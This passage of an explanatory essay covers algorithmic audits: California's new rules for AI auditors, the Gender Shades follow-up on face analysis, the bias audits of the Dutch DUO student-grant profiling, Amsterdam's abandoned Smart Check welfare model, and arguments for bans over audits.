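The agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint. It can remove her from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but must first give her a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. The law sets no fines of its own, and its enforcement provisions do not mention people who sell audits without registering, so the state may need other laws to stop them.

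Licensed accountants and their firms still have to register, but if they follow their profession's standards, they count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and the contents of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This arrangement avoids duplicate rules for people who already have a regulator, but the profession's standards were not written to address discrimination by software. It could also strengthen the position of the large accounting firms.

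Registration fees might do the same. The agency expects to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, far more than a small non-profit could easily afford.

### How the waiting periods changed

The first drafts were stricter about moving between auditor and client. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that the waiting periods were meant to prevent collusion. Legislators weakened both on 25 August 2026, two weeks before the governor signed the bill:

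| Version | Moving from auditee to auditor | Moving from auditor to auditee |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | No waiting period | No job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit |
| April 2025 | No audit if the auditee had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | No job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit |
| Final law | A firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the auditee in the matter under audit | No waiting period, but no seeking, negotiating or accepting a job during the audit |

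The final law lets an auditor apply for a job with the auditee and start work within days of finishing the audit. She breaks the rule only if she looked for the job before finishing. An outsider would find that hard to prove, whereas anyone could have checked whether she had waited 12 months.

The narrower rule on former employees is easier to defend, because someone who worked in an auditee's canteen last year has no reason to protect its hiring algorithm. The change also makes clear that the rule applies to individuals. The earlier draft could have been read strictly to mean that an auditee had "employed" a firm by paying it for last year's audit.

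The August amendments also deleted an explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. The final law instead requires objective and impartial judgement in reporting, which is broader but less precise.

### California's voluntary scheme

The second law creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognition and the procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. The law's final text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

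The agency has to consider applicants' technical expertise, their independence and how they handle conflicts of interest. An organisation may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The company therefore can't pay a bonus for a pass, though it can still hire a different organisation the next year. Each recognised organisation must also send the state an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

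The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Most of the debate was about powerful general-purpose models, but the definition of AI is broad enough to include hiring and welfare software.

Earlier drafts would have rewarded companies for taking part by giving them legal protection. In one, certification by a state-approved private body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Developers could thus have gained legal protection from certifiers they paid. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.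 Legislators also dropped a proposed commission to write safety standards.

### Should rules for auditors come first?

Supporters of the two laws want competent auditors to exist before the state requires audits. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that a register would help companies find auditors as their legal duties increase. TechEquity Action cited automated systems for unemployment benefits and health insurance with error rates above 90%, and thought independent audits might have caught the errors. The AI developer Anthropic supported both laws and said that verification organisations could "check the homework" of developers. A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, supported the register and could profit from it.

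The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, replied that California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit and what the audit should examine. It also objected that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, so a state designation could make weak auditors look credible. It added that companies might feel pressure to buy a supposedly voluntary audit because it can serve as evidence in court. The association prefers international standards and self-assessment by companies. Its members include the hiring software company Workday and the audit firm EY.

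Its objection about qualifications is strong, because the law leaves nearly everything to criteria that the agency hasn't written yet. The argument about timing is weaker, because New York City required audits before anyone had settled how auditors should work, and employers published tables that the public could barely compare. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the Californian laws to be a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". If she is right, the agency could use the time until 2029 to find out which auditors are competent, but it would have to check more than the forms they fill in.

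## Do audits change the systems they examine?

An auditee can ignore an audit even when the auditor is independent and competent and the findings are right. Most of the auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* had recommended changes that never happened. Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits and concluded that only some led to the accountability they were meant to produce. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, because the threat of one makes an organisation answer questions and change its behaviour. He compares his model of accountability with the seven audit stages described by Ojewale and co-authors, which run from discovering a harm to publicising the results and don't include changing the system.

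Even when a system improves after an audit, the audit may not be the reason, since companies update their software all the time. To find out, researchers have to test the system again, preferably alongside similar systems that the first audit left out. The best-known attempt to do this tested software that analyses faces.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

*Gender Shades* grew out of Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, inspired by her own difficulties with face detection, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In May 2017 she and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so the test included far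 more dark-skinned women than the usual collections. All three made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru then followed the computer security custom of warning a company about a flaw before telling the public. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months.

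In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, and they published the results in 2019. They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rates between the groups with the most and the fewest errors, in percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
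|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

Amazon and Kairos, in the last two rows, can't serve as a control group because nobody had tested them in 2017. Their products may have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so at least one of the "unnamed" companies knew about the problem.

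The better evidence that the audit mattered comes from the three named companies. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women, the group whose treatment the audit had exposed, fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, much more than for any other group. The companies did not have the test photographs, so they can't have trained their software on them. It seems very likely that the audit at least hastened the improvement.

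The improvement was narrow, though. An audit that measures one fault gives a company a reason to fix that fault, by whatever means are convenient. The improvement here was in guessing people's gender, which is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly match two African American or Asian faces as two white ones. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. To make its software work on more kinds of faces, IBM compiled a dataset of photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them.

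The larger changes began in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, when IBM left the market for general face recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to US police until a federal law regulated the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender, which the audit had tested. It would be wrong to credit the audit with decisions that the companies made during a national protest movement, although campaigners had been citing it for years.

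### A student grant and three simple rules

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used three rules to help decide whose address to check. Students got more risk points if they were younger, were in vocational education, or lived near their parents. DUO's staff chose whom to visit, starting with the highest scores, and an outside firm sent the inspectors. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the address, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine. DUO scored more than 350,000 students with these rules, none of which used a student's origin.

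The case began in June 2023, when three Dutch news organisations reported on a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. In 367 of 376 court cases, the student had a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Only 32 of the 70 lawyers had supplied figures, and students who go to court may differ from those who pay up, but it is hard to see how this could explain a share of 98%. Before any audit had taken place, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the use of the rules, and DUO began to choose students at random.

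Two audits followed, one by the accounting firm PwC for the ministry and one by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, for DUO. Neither auditor had data on students' origins at first, so PwC used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It concluded that DUO had probably checked students from neighbourhoods with a high share more often than their risk profile justified. Algorithm Audit was milder, calling the profile "effective and simple" in the summary of its *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* and declining to judge whether the rules discriminated until it had better data. But its analysis of random checks that DUO had made in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education predicted abuse poorly. Distance from the parents' home had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

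Statistics Netherlands then supplied figures on students' origin, and Algorithm Audit examined the process again. The rules had labelled students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff had then selected them for a home visit six times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials had discriminated on purpose. Their instructions, for example, exempted student houses from visits and treated registration at a relative's address as a reason to visit. An auditor who had examined only the three rules would have missed most of the disparity.

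Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government before this second analysis was ready. In the Dutch education ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament of 1 March, he accepted final responsibility and conceded that the ministry and DUO had not dealt properly with warnings about bias between 2010 and 2022.

Repaying the students took longer. In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit to one student, because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. The new minister, Eppo Bruins, expected other courts to agree. In a further letter to parliament that November, he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012 that had resulted from the old selection process. This applied to about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14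 million for administration.

The audits helped provide the legal grounds for this decision. Under Dutch law a closed case normally stays closed, but DUO must reconsider it if new facts emerge that the student could not have raised earlier. Bruins judged that the discrimination was such a fact, since only the work of PwC and Algorithm Audit had revealed it. He acknowledged that some students who had cheated would also get their money back. The evidence against them was unlawful, and it was too late to collect more. According to the trade publication Computable, the Dutch data-protection authority also found that the algorithm had discriminated and that DUO had never evaluated it.

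*First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (Erasmus Magazine, 2025) reported that in February 2025 Bruins wanted to start by paying about €200,000 to a first group. DUO did not begin the reversals until September and expects to finish them in 2028. In an April 2026 letter, a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was also liable for the harm its decisions had caused. The state will offer €500 to students who had a home visit but no penalty. Penalised students can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask DUO to assess their individual losses. The ministry expects this second scheme to cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration. DUO will run the scheme, although some students questioned whether the agency that had penalised them could judge their claims objectively.

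*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which several members of Algorithm Audit helped write, uses the records of 298,882 students to test a tool that might have helped someone notice the disparity sooner, without data on origin. The tool sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and finds the cluster that the system flags most often. At DUO, students in this cluster were more often in vocational education and living near their parents, which matched the groups in which the official statistics revealed a disparity. DUO's rules gave points for exactly those characteristics, so the tool had partly rediscovered the rules, which makes the match less impressive. To connect the cluster to origin, someone still needed to know, or ask, who tends to live near their parents. The paper presents the tool as a starting point for experts, who would have to judge whether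 the treatment of a cluster amounts to discrimination.

### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam knew about scandals of this kind when it began to design Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to screen welfare applications and pick out those that deserved investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right about them more often.

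The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how carefully the city developed its model. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age. They hired Deloitte to advise them and consulted the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded them to drop some variables but told them in March 2022 to abandon the whole experiment.

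The city then tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
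| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure, although the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last one.

To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more to cases in which one had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion, and in the next test the two groups had almost equal shares of wrongly flagged people. As a side effect, the correction widened the gap on the last measure in the table and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often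 than other people.

Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications in a pilot that covered nearly 1,600. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also referred more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to refer.

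The model failed partly because it greatly overestimated how common wrongdoing was. More than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference has a z-score of about 1.8, just short of statistical significance.

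The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he could hardly have defended an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. This account is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or with the figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports. Stopping was reasonable even if chance explains some of the bias, because a model that is no better than caseworkers offers little benefit to justify the risk.

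But when the city tested its existing process while developing the model, it found that caseworkers were biased too, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It went back to that process anyway, and has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. The audit ended the model but did not change the caseworkers' process, which people still face.

### Why these audits had consequences

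Publicity forced the first step at DUO, and fear of publicity contributed to the decision in Amsterdam. But the effect of publicity depends on what the public learns. The Dutch government had told parliament about DUO's three criteria more than a decade before the scandal, and parliament accepted the same process again when the basic grant returned. The rules looked harmless on paper, but people objected once they heard who was being accused.

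In both Dutch cases, one identifiable person could stop the system and had to answer for it to elected representatives. That is much rarer in the private sector, where the vendor and the employer can blame each other. Companies do sometimes act without being forced, as when the developer of the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and co-authors studied worked with them to change what the algorithm predicted. But in New York, employers could publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the system, and the city's enforcement was weak.

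Courts and regulators had their influence later, and they mainly affected compensation. DUO abandoned its rules 16 months before the ruling in Overijssel. But the government would have had much less reason to repay 10,000 people, most of whom had not sued, if it had not faced the prospect of losing in court.

Follow-up tests repeatedly contradicted the first results. Algorithm Audit's second analysis made its earlier summary look far too favourable, and Amsterdam's pilot showed that a correction that had worked on old applications did not work on new ones. If the city had stopped testing after the correction, it would have put the model into full use with a favourable bias report.

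It also helps to test a system while it is still easy to abandon. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €535,000 on Smart Check, not counting all of its staff's time. The two DUO schemes should cost about €141 million, of which roughly €54 million is administration. A national system that ran for 11 years would cost more to undo than a city's pilot in any case, but the students also lost years that payments cannot restore.

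These three cases are famous because change followed the audits. Audits that organisations ignored leave few traces, so three successes can't show how often publicity or a responsible minister is enough to bring about change.

### Bans instead of audits

Some critics object to audits even when they lead to better models. The AI Now Institute argues that audits check procedures and performance, when the law should instead set firm limits on what companies may do. Companies can treat audits as a cost of doing business, and an approved system gains legitimacy that it may not deserve. Unlike the complaint about audit washing, this criticism also applies to honest and thorough audits. AI Now quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who fear that the focus on fairness and accountability stops people from asking, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

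AI Now is also wary of inviting affected communities to take part in audits, because they do unpaid work and the company can then present their participation as consent. Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where the Participation Council could influence which variables the model used, but the city carried on when the council said not to build the model at all.

A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), a report on fraud detection at DUO, calls for strict regulation of such profiling. The EU has already banned a few uses of AI, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work.

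Defenders of audits usually reply that campaigners can't win a ban without evidence, which audits supply. AI Now accepts much of this, since it credits outside audits such as *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's with galvanising campaigns against harmful systems. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters to three federal agencies, and in 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned their own departments from using face recognition.

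But a court can stop a system without evidence of bias. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to detect welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* quotes the judges' concern about "a risk" of links based on bias. They did not need proof that SyRI had discriminated, and the government had never disclosed the model that could have provided it. A privacy lawsuit can therefore end a system that no outsider has been able to audit. The DUO students, however, needed evidence that the process that had selected them was discriminatory, and they could not have obtained it without the audits.

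After a ban, the decision must also still be made in some other way. The alternative may have its own biases, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, and at DUO the human step made the disparity worse. Random selection avoids both problems, and DUO has used it since 2023. The ministry does not consider it a lasting solution, because inspectors will visit more honest students for every case of abuse they find. The ministry is working on a new risk-based process and has promised to have independent experts test it and to check it periodically once it is in use.

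Those checks will be much more informative if DUO continues to choose some students at random. If it visits only high-risk students, it can't learn how much abuse there is among the rest, or whether the profile works better than random selection. DUO could have used its random samples from 2014 and 2017 to discover that two of its three rules were weak, years before journalists began investigating.
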